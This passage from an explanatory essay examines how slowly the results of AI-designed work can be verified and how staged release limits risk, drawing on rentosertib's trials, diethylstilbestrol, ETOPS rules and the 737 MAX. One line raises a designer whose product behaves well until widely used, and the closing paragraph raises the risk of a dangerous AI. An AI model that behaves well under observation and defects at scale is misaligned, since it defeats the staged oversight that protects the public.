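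Rentosertib is now at the same stage. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced its phase 3 trial on 7 July and reported on 9 September that the first patient had taken the drug. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy, and measure how much lung capacity the patients lose over 52 weeks. No regulator has approved rentosertib so far.

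Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) reports that Insilico expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030. The company chose the final molecule in early 2021, after about a year and a half of work, so the whole project would take about 11 years. Conventional discovery might have added another two or three. An AI system that found the target and designed the drug in an afternoon would have saved only a further year and a half.

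### Which delays people can shorten

Most of the three years that Insilico plans for phase 3 will go on finding patients. The company expects recruitment to take about 26 months, so each centre will enrol one patient about every four months. The time to a result is roughly

patients ÷ (centres × patients per centre per month) + follow-up + analysis

With 94 centres recruiting at the same rate, the results would arrive 13 months sooner. Boehringer Ingelheim recruited in 36 countries, so it had the main result of its much larger trial about two years after starting it. But the results would take at least a year with any number of centres, because the trial follows each patient for 52 weeks.

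Developers of COVID-19 vaccines showed that much of the waiting can be avoided when money is plentiful. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in July 2020, with about 44,000 volunteers, while they were still analysing earlier trials. COVID-19 was spreading so fast that 170 participants had caught it by mid-November, 162 of them in the placebo group, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in December. The trial was too small to reveal a rare heart inflammation, mainly in young men, which doctors recognised in 2021 after millions of people had been vaccinated. The inflammation usually began within days of vaccination, so a larger trial could have found it without lasting any longer.

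Robots can speed up the work before trials. *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent* describes an automated laboratory that tested rentosertib on ageing human cells and analysed images of them. Such a laboratory can run all night and test many samples at once. But tests on cells in a dish could not have revealed the liver problems and diarrhoea that led some patients to stop taking the drug.

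A company can also save time by skipping a step rather than doing it faster. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped phase 2b in China, which companies normally use to confirm the best dose in more patients. Insilico will therefore start its largest trial knowing less about the dose, and if it has chosen the wrong one, skipping the phase could add more time than it saved.

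### Diethylstilbestrol and harms that appear late

Some harms begin so long after treatment that a larger trial would not help detect them. Diethylstilbestrol is a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, a use the FDA approved in 1947. In 1953 researchers in Chicago published a trial in which about 840 women took the drug and about 800 took a placebo. The drug did not prevent miscarriages, but doctors went on prescribing it for almost two decades.

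In April 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women with cancer of the vagina, a disease that doctors had hardly ever seen at that age. They compared each patient with four healthy women born at the same hospital at about the same time. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol during the pregnancy, while none of the 32 other mothers had. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the exposed woman in each group of five would have been the patient one time in five. The chance of this in all seven groups is (1/5)⁷, or one in 78,125. In November 1971 the FDA told doctors to stop giving the drug to pregnant women.

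Most of the cancers appeared when the daughters were in their late teens or early twenties. Let h(t) be the yearly rate at which a harm appears t years after treatment. If N people take a drug and researchers follow them for T years,

expected number of harms = N × ∫ h(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

If the risk of harm at time t, h(t), is zero until year fifteen, a one-year trial will find no cases, whether it has 10,000 patients or 10 million. A trial of 10,000 patients for one year and a trial of 500 patients for 20 years both give 10,000 patient-years of exposure. Only the 20-year trial could detect the harm, because 2,500 of its patient-years come after year fifteen.

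A trial that runs long enough can still be too small to detect a rare harm. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed the cancer. The women who took the drug in the Chicago trial probably had about 400 daughters, so researchers who followed all of them into adulthood would have had only a one in three chance of seeing even one case.

### When an early sign can stand in for a late harm

People can avoid the wait for an outcome if an early measurement reliably predicts it. In the 1990s, trials of several HIV drugs showed that patients with less of the virus in their blood after treatment lived longer. Regulators then began to accept the level of virus after about six months as evidence that a drug worked, so companies no longer had to wait for enough patients to fall ill or die.

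Rentosertib has possible markers of this kind. Insilico's scientists found that blood levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in scarring, fell during treatment, and fell more in patients whose lungs improved. This is promising, but it comes from a 12-week trial of 71 patients. Suppressing extra heartbeats also looked like a good sign until the CAST trial. To justify relying on COL1A1, researchers would have to show in several trials that drugs that lower it also keep patients alive longer.

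Short-lived animals can sometimes provide an early warning too. Mice whose mothers received diethylstilbestrol developed tumours like those seen in humans, and did so within about 18 months, though researchers found this only after the human cases. But thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, does little harm to unborn mice.

Like the oven test for chips, all these shortcuts require some idea of how the harm happens. If nobody can explain how an AI-designed drug works, doctors may have to follow patients for many years.

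### When AI produces designs faster than people can test them

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues judged in July 2026 that scientists could already generate candidate discoveries faster than they could verify them, and that no AI system had yet made a new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help. Insilico says it now averages 13 months from starting a project to choosing a drug for clinical testing. Its phase 3 trial alone will take three times as long.

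The shortage will be worst where tests need patients. Suppose AI systems produced 100 promising drugs for pulmonary fibrosis, and each needed a 320-patient trial like rentosertib's. Recruiting the 32,000 patients would take more than 200 years at the pace Insilico expects from its 47 centres. Hospitals could reduce the number of patients by testing several drugs against one placebo group, but not by enough to clear a backlog of 100 drugs. Ten separate trials with 160 patients in each group need 3,200 patients, while a shared trial of the same ten drugs needs 1,760.

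Laboratories will therefore have to leave most designs untested, and they will probably use AI predictions to decide which to test. This is sensible as long as nobody treats a prediction as a test result.

Testing more designs can also produce many false successes. Suppose a binding test detects 90 percent of the proteins that bind and wrongly passes 5 percent of those that don't. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 designs.

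| Share of designs that really bind | Real binders that pass | Others that pass | Passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 99 | about 45 | 69% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

With the less selective designer, a laboratory that announced every pass would be wrong about 85 percent of the time. If it retested the 59 or so designs that passed, using a method with the same accuracy but independent errors, about 77 percent of those that passed again would be real. The second round adds little work because it covers so few designs, but it is easy to skip when thousands of new designs are waiting for their first test.

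### The cases compared

The table compares these cases with ones from mathematics, cryptography and driving. The AI system's computing time did not determine how long verification took in any of them.

| Case | What people compared it with | Time taken | Step that set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | The rules of logic, using proof checkers | 1 day from release to certification | Running the checkers |
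| Kepler proof | The same | 16 years from announcement to a finished formal proof | Writing the formal proof by hand |
| AIFS | The weather that followed | Just over 2 years from the first competitive models to regular service | Building the system and running it live for 16 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Unpublished laboratory structures | Several months for results, then 8 more until public release | Measuring the structures, mostly in advance |
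| GPT-6.2's minibinders | Binding in a laboratory | Probably weeks for the binding test, with drug tests still to come | Making and testing the proteins |
| SIKE | Attacks by other cryptographers | 11 years until it was broken | Waiting for someone to think of the attack |
| Waymo | Crashes of human drivers | Years of driving to compare injuries, with deaths still unsettled | Driving enough miles |
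| Rentosertib | A placebo | About 11 years from start to planned approval | Recruiting patients and following each for a year |
| Diethylstilbestrol | The health of the patients' daughters | 24 years from approval for use in pregnancy to discovery of the cancers | Waiting for the daughters to grow up |

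## Widening use in steps as evidence grows

In a staged release, people widen the use of a technology in steps, and take each step only after seeing the evidence from the last. This lets them begin using something unexplained long before its record would justify general use. Rentosertib, the lung drug that Insilico's AI designed, is being released this way. Its developers gave it first to healthy volunteers and then to a few dozen patients, and have now begun a much larger trial. Nobody outside a clinical trial can take it yet.

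### When to take the next step

The next step is worth taking if

B > P × L

B is what people gain by taking the step now instead of after more testing, so it includes what they would lose by waiting. A patient with a fatal disease loses far more from a year's delay than someone who wants a better phone. P is the highest chance, consistent with the evidence, of a failure during the step. L is the worst credible loss, including all the harm that could happen before somebody noticed the failure and stopped it.

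Suppose one of the unexplained amplifiers has completed 3,000 starts without failing. The rule of three lets engineers claim that it fails on at most one start in 1,000. If the next step is 300 more starts, P is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26 percent. In a phone, the worst credible loss might be a few dropped calls, worth perhaps $5, so P × L is $1.30 and almost any benefit justifies the step. In a car's radar, a failure could kill a pedestrian. If the car maker values a life at $10 million, P × L is $2.6 million, or more than $8,600 per start.

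Testing alone would need 30 million failure-free starts to bring that figure down to $1 per start. The car maker could reduce L much sooner by leaving the old radar in control and running the new one beside it, so that a failure of the new amplifier would only be logged. The 300 starts would then carry almost no risk and still count as evidence.

### Why the same evidence can justify one use and not another

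The amplifier has the same record in the phone and in the car. Philosophers discuss such cases as problems of inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because evidence never completely proves a claim and how much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he said people should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

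Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a claim is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. The engineers would then report their limit of one failure in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence, and the phone maker and the car maker would each make their own decision. This division is sensible, but the engineers still have to make some judgements, such as whether to count a strange reading during a test as a failure, as a car maker would want.

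Littlewood and Strigini apply similar reasoning to regulators. When nobody can show before use that a system meets a strict safety target, regulators could set a looser one for its early use. Littlewood and Strigini think regulators should then openly present this as a political decision about acceptable risk, instead of overstating the technical evidence to justify it.

### How large a step can be

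Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge gives a rough limit on the size of each step. After t0 uses without a failure, the chance of another t without one is t0/(t + t0). For this to be 90 percent, t has to be one ninth of t0, so total use can grow by only about 11 percent per step. After 1,000 uses, the next step is 111 uses, and the one after that is 123. Going from 1,000 uses to a million takes

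ln 1,000 / ln(10/9) ≈ 66 steps

Each step is fairly safe, but the whole path is not. Multiplying the chances for successive steps gives

(1,000/1,111) × (1,111/1,235) × … = 1,000/1,000,000

because each number on the bottom cancels the next one on the top. The chance of reaching a million uses without a failure is therefore 0.1 percent, and it would be the same with any number of steps. What changes is how many failures happen before anyone can react. The last column of the table assumes that all the uses in a step happen at once, so nobody can stop halfway through.

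| Growth per step | Steps needed | Chance that a step has no failure | Chance that the whole path has none | Average failures in a step that has any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 66 | 90% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Doubling | 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Tenfold | 3 | 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| All at once | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

When use widens in small steps, people will probably discover a failure after one accident instead of a thousand and can then stop, although the steps do not prevent the failure itself. This helps only if people can detect the harm, each failure does limited damage, and they can withdraw the product or repair the damage.

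### Taking larger steps with prior confidence

Most engineers know something about a product before they release it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a way to use this knowledge while keeping the risk at each stage acceptable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that the method bases each stage on a cautious prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period. As safe use accumulates, the prediction improves and the next stage can be larger.

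A similar calculation shows how much prior confidence can contribute. Suppose the engineers are 90 percent confident that the amplifier has no fault that could make it fail. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, they assume whichever failure rate would make the next step most dangerous. They can then increase total use by about 29 percent at each step and still have a 99 percent chance of completing that step without a failure. Without the prior confidence, they could increase it by only 1 percent. If their 90 percent confidence is justified, the chance of reaching a million uses without a failure is at least 90 percent.

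It may not be. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which safety assessments before use went badly wrong. Strigini (2025) gives an example of how much even a small doubt matters. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a system fails once in 10 million missions, as its designers say, and a 10 percent chance that they are wrong and it fails once in 100. The overall chance of failure on the first mission is

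0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

Almost all of the estimated risk comes from the possibility that the designers are wrong. A design 10 times better on paper would hardly lower the estimate, but a period of safe, closely monitored use would lower it quickly.

A step can also extend use to new conditions instead of more users. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which engineers start with 80 percent confidence in a driverless car, and 90 percent confidence that it will do no worse in the new conditions than in the old ones. After 200 failure-free test scenarios in the new conditions, their confidence in the car in those conditions is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9 percent, but further ones add very little.

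### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

Aviation has used staged release for half a century to decide how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport. If one engine fails over the ocean, the pilots have to reach land on the other. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore kept most of these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at one-engine speed. Flights beyond that limit come under rules known as ETOPS.

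The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency gradually let twin-engine airplanes fly farther from an airport. In 1977 it allowed some flights in the Caribbean to go up to 75 minutes away. It raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985, so that airlines could use these airplanes between the United States and Europe, and to 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed 207 minutes over the North Pacific when weather or airport conditions ruled out a 180-minute route. The 2007 rule allowed flights up to 240 minutes away and, in some parts of the world, even farther.

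Under the 1988 guidance, a combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before its first approval, and a year of flights up to 120 minutes from an airport before the limit could rise to 180. An airline needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before flying 180-minute ones. There was also a limit on how often crews had to shut down an engine in flight. The table gives the limits from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, a technical appendix to its rules. The last column is the maximum flying time to an airport multiplied by the square of the shutdown rate, with the first row set to 100.

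| Maximum time from an airport | Year the FAA introduced it | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Relative risk of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 24 |
| 240 minutes | 2007 | 0.01 | 8 |

The rate is squared because two engines have to fail. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) added route length and average distance to an airport to this calculation, and concluded that at a rate of about 0.01, independent engine failures were practically no reason to limit distance. Each time the FAA let airlines fly farther, it tightened the engine standard by more than enough to compensate.

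This worked because a single shutdown is common enough to count and usually harmless. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, one of the two engines would shut down on about one 10-hour flight in 2,500, and the other would fail during a three-hour diversion about six times in 100,000. Both would happen on about one flight in 42 million. By the rule of three, airlines would need 125 million flights without a double failure to show this directly. At the same rate, about five single shutdowns would occur in only 250,000 engine-hours. A test of that length is still fairly weak, since an engine with twice the permitted rate would have about a 7 percent chance of passing, so the FAA kept monitoring the engines after approval.

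The FAA calculates the engine shutdown rate for the world fleet over the previous 12 months, and can order corrections or withdraw an approval if the rate rises too far. It uses more judgement with a single airline. Ten aircraft might fly 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is above the strictest limit but may be bad luck. In such a case, the FAA asks the airline to investigate and does not withdraw approval based on the rate alone.

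US airlines made fewer than 1,000 twin-engine ETOPS flights a month worldwide in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Engine shutdown rates fell by more than half over the same period, which the FAA attributes partly to improvements required for ETOPS. Airbus' *EASA certifies A330neo for “beyond 180 minutes” ETOPS* (2019) put the ETOPS total for the company's own twin-engine airliners at over 20 million flight hours.

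### When the second engine was not independent

Squaring the rate is valid only if losing one engine does not make the other more likely to fail. In April 2018 the FAA learned that this was false for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), certain compressor blades could vibrate at high thrust until they cracked. When one engine stops, the pilots normally increase the thrust of the other and may keep it high for hours, so a long diversion could cause the second engine to fail.

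AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports that the FAA cut the diversion-time limit for the affected aircraft from 330 minutes to 140. Engines of this type powered about a quarter of the 787 fleet. The order took effect on the day of publication and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. The FAA acted before any of these aircraft had lost both engines on a diversion, because inspectors had been finding cracked blades and investigating single failures. Airlines could comply without grounding the aircraft by moving them to routes closer to airports.

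A staged release is reversible only if somebody measures a warning sign that appears before a disaster, an authority can reduce the technology's use, and users have an alternative. That alternative can become less available as the technology spreads. For example, a hospital that dismisses the staff who used to read its scans can no longer switch off its AI system on the day it finds a fault.

### Bishop's argument from repairs and safeguards

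In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Peter Bishop (2013) argues that a system can be safe enough even if its software never reaches extreme reliability. He first compares what tests can show with what happens in service. If testing shows only that each critical system fails less than once in 10,000 hours, then with 100 such systems per airliner and 50 million flight hours a year, there could be 500,000 fatal accidents annually. The actual number of accidents from all causes was about 40.

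In Bishop's model, a fault in the design stays in every copy until a failure reveals it and engineers remove it. Let p_fix be the chance that they succeed after any one failure. On average it then takes 1/p_fix failures to get rid of the fault. If the software starts with N dangerous faults, and safeguards outside it let a proportion p_acc of failures turn into accidents,

expected accidents over the fleet's whole life ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

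This limit does not depend on the failure rate, because engineers find and remove faults sooner in software that fails more often. Bishop gives an example with one dangerous fault, a 10 percent chance of fixing it after each failure, and safeguards that stop 999 out of 1,000 failures from becoming accidents. The expected totals for the whole fleet are then 10 failures and 0.01 accidents, however many aircraft it contains.

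This result holds only if airlines ground the fleet after each failure until engineers have tried to repair the fault. If the aircraft keep flying, the expected number of accidents again depends on the failure rate. If the software fails once in 10,000 hours, the fleet grows and each repair takes three months, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles to 0.021. Over five years, this is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion if nobody repaired any faults. If the software failed 10 times as often, there would be fewer than three times as many accidents.

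The 737 MAX shows why the delay matters. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and investigators soon suspected software that pushed the nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, and 157 more people died in a second crash in March 2019. Pilots were supposed to be the safeguard outside the software, but they were a much weaker one than Boeing had assumed.

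Bishop accepts that regulators do not currently allow this kind of argument, and that the first users may face more risk than later ones. The model also assumes that repairs add no new faults, but Littlewood and Strigini consider such faults a serious danger. Bishop would use the model mainly to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were false, there would still be a good chance (98 percent in the example) that the fault would never cause an accident.

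For an unexplained design, p_fix is the weakest part of the calculation, because engineers who do not know how the amplifier works may struggle to find out why it failed. If p_fix falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the expected number of accidents rises tenfold, so even a partial explanation would be useful after release. But the car maker can also fix the problem without understanding it, by replacing the new amplifier with the old model.

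### Where staged release fails

A first step must be small enough that its failure would be survivable. There may be no such step if the worst credible loss is permanent and worldwide, as with an engineered microbe that spreads by itself. Some less dramatic harms are also irreversible. A company can stop using a broken cipher within days, but an attacker who recorded its earlier messages can still read them.

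Delayed harm causes a different problem, because every step looks successful until the harm appears. Suppose a metal track in the amplifier cracks after three years, and the car maker increases the number in use by 11 percent every month. By the time the first one cracks, after 36 steps, there are more than 40 times as many amplifiers on the road. If the car maker had doubled the number every year instead, there would be only eight times as many. To learn about such a fault before widening use, the car maker would have to make each step last longer than the delay. Small increases do not help much if they follow one another quickly.

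Some designs also behave differently at scale. An amplifier that leaks radio waves sideways may cause no trouble when one car in 1,000 has it, but could blind other cars' radars when half the cars on a motorway do. London's Millennium Bridge had this kind of fault. It swayed so much under the crowds on its opening day in June 2000 that its owners closed it two days later. When engineers then tested it with more and more people, it hardly moved until about 160 were on one span, and then the swaying suddenly grew. Trials with 50 and then 100 people would not have revealed the fault. Adding people gradually would still have limited the danger if somebody was watching for movement and could clear the bridge.

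Staged release also gives no protection against a strategic designer whose product behaves well until it is in wide use.

### Whether competition leaves enough time

At one step a month, the 66 steps from 1,000 uses to a million would take five and a half years. A rival that doubled its use every month would reach a million in ten months. Even an honest company has a reason to move too fast, because its estimate of B includes the gain from keeping customers it would otherwise lose to the rival. Those customers would get a similar product anyway, so most of this gain to the company is not a gain to society.

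Such pressure appears to affect safety. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing's race to match a new Airbus model had contributed to the failures behind the 737 MAX crashes. Airlines also pressed the FAA for longer ETOPS limits from the start, and their trade association asked for the 207-minute limit in 1999. Manufacturers did not want to wait for years of service either. The FAA (2003) explained that in 1994 it had agreed to conditions under which the Boeing 777 could receive 180-minute approval as soon as it entered service, without the usual service record. Van Wagenen (2014) reports in *EASA Certifies A350 XWB for Up To 370 Minute ETOPS* that European regulators approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes before any airline had flown it with passengers.

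Those approvals can also support the opposite conclusion. The FAA replaced the requirement for experience with other evidence. Manufacturers had to show that they had corrected the problems of their earlier aircraft, run the engine through a long test and take it apart, and fly the longest diversions on one engine. Competition led them to find a quicker source of evidence, and the 777 went on to have a good safety record. The 787's blade problem shows the limits of this approach, since it came to light only after years in service.

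Rapid expansion did not work for the driverless taxi company Cruise. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and its rival Waymo to sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and Cruise was expanding rapidly into other cities. That October, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service at the end of 2024. Waymo had expanded more gradually and now operates in several cities. But Cruise had also withheld information about the accident from regulators, so its rapid expansion was not the only reason it failed.

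Companies can complete the steps faster without skipping any if they share evidence. An airline with 10 aircraft would need more than three years to reach 250,000 engine-hours, while 100 aircraft belonging to several airlines would need about four months. The FAA can combine these records because its rules require competitors to report engine failures. Littlewood and Strigini complain that market incentives to keep such information secret have slowed learning about software.

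The disagreement is sharpest over technologies that no single authority controls. When the FAA let the 777 fly 180-minute routes from the beginning, European regulators still made their own airlines complete a year at 120 minutes, and neither decision bound the other side. A country can refuse to let an aircraft take off, but it has no such power over a microbe or a self-spreading program released elsewhere, so one developer who skips the steps can expose everyone. If several developers can build a dangerous AI soon after the first, as Eliezer Yudkowsky expects, a careful developer will have little time to complete the steps. People more optimistic about staged release have to assume either that governments can hold all the leading developers to the same steps or that early failures will be small enough to survive.
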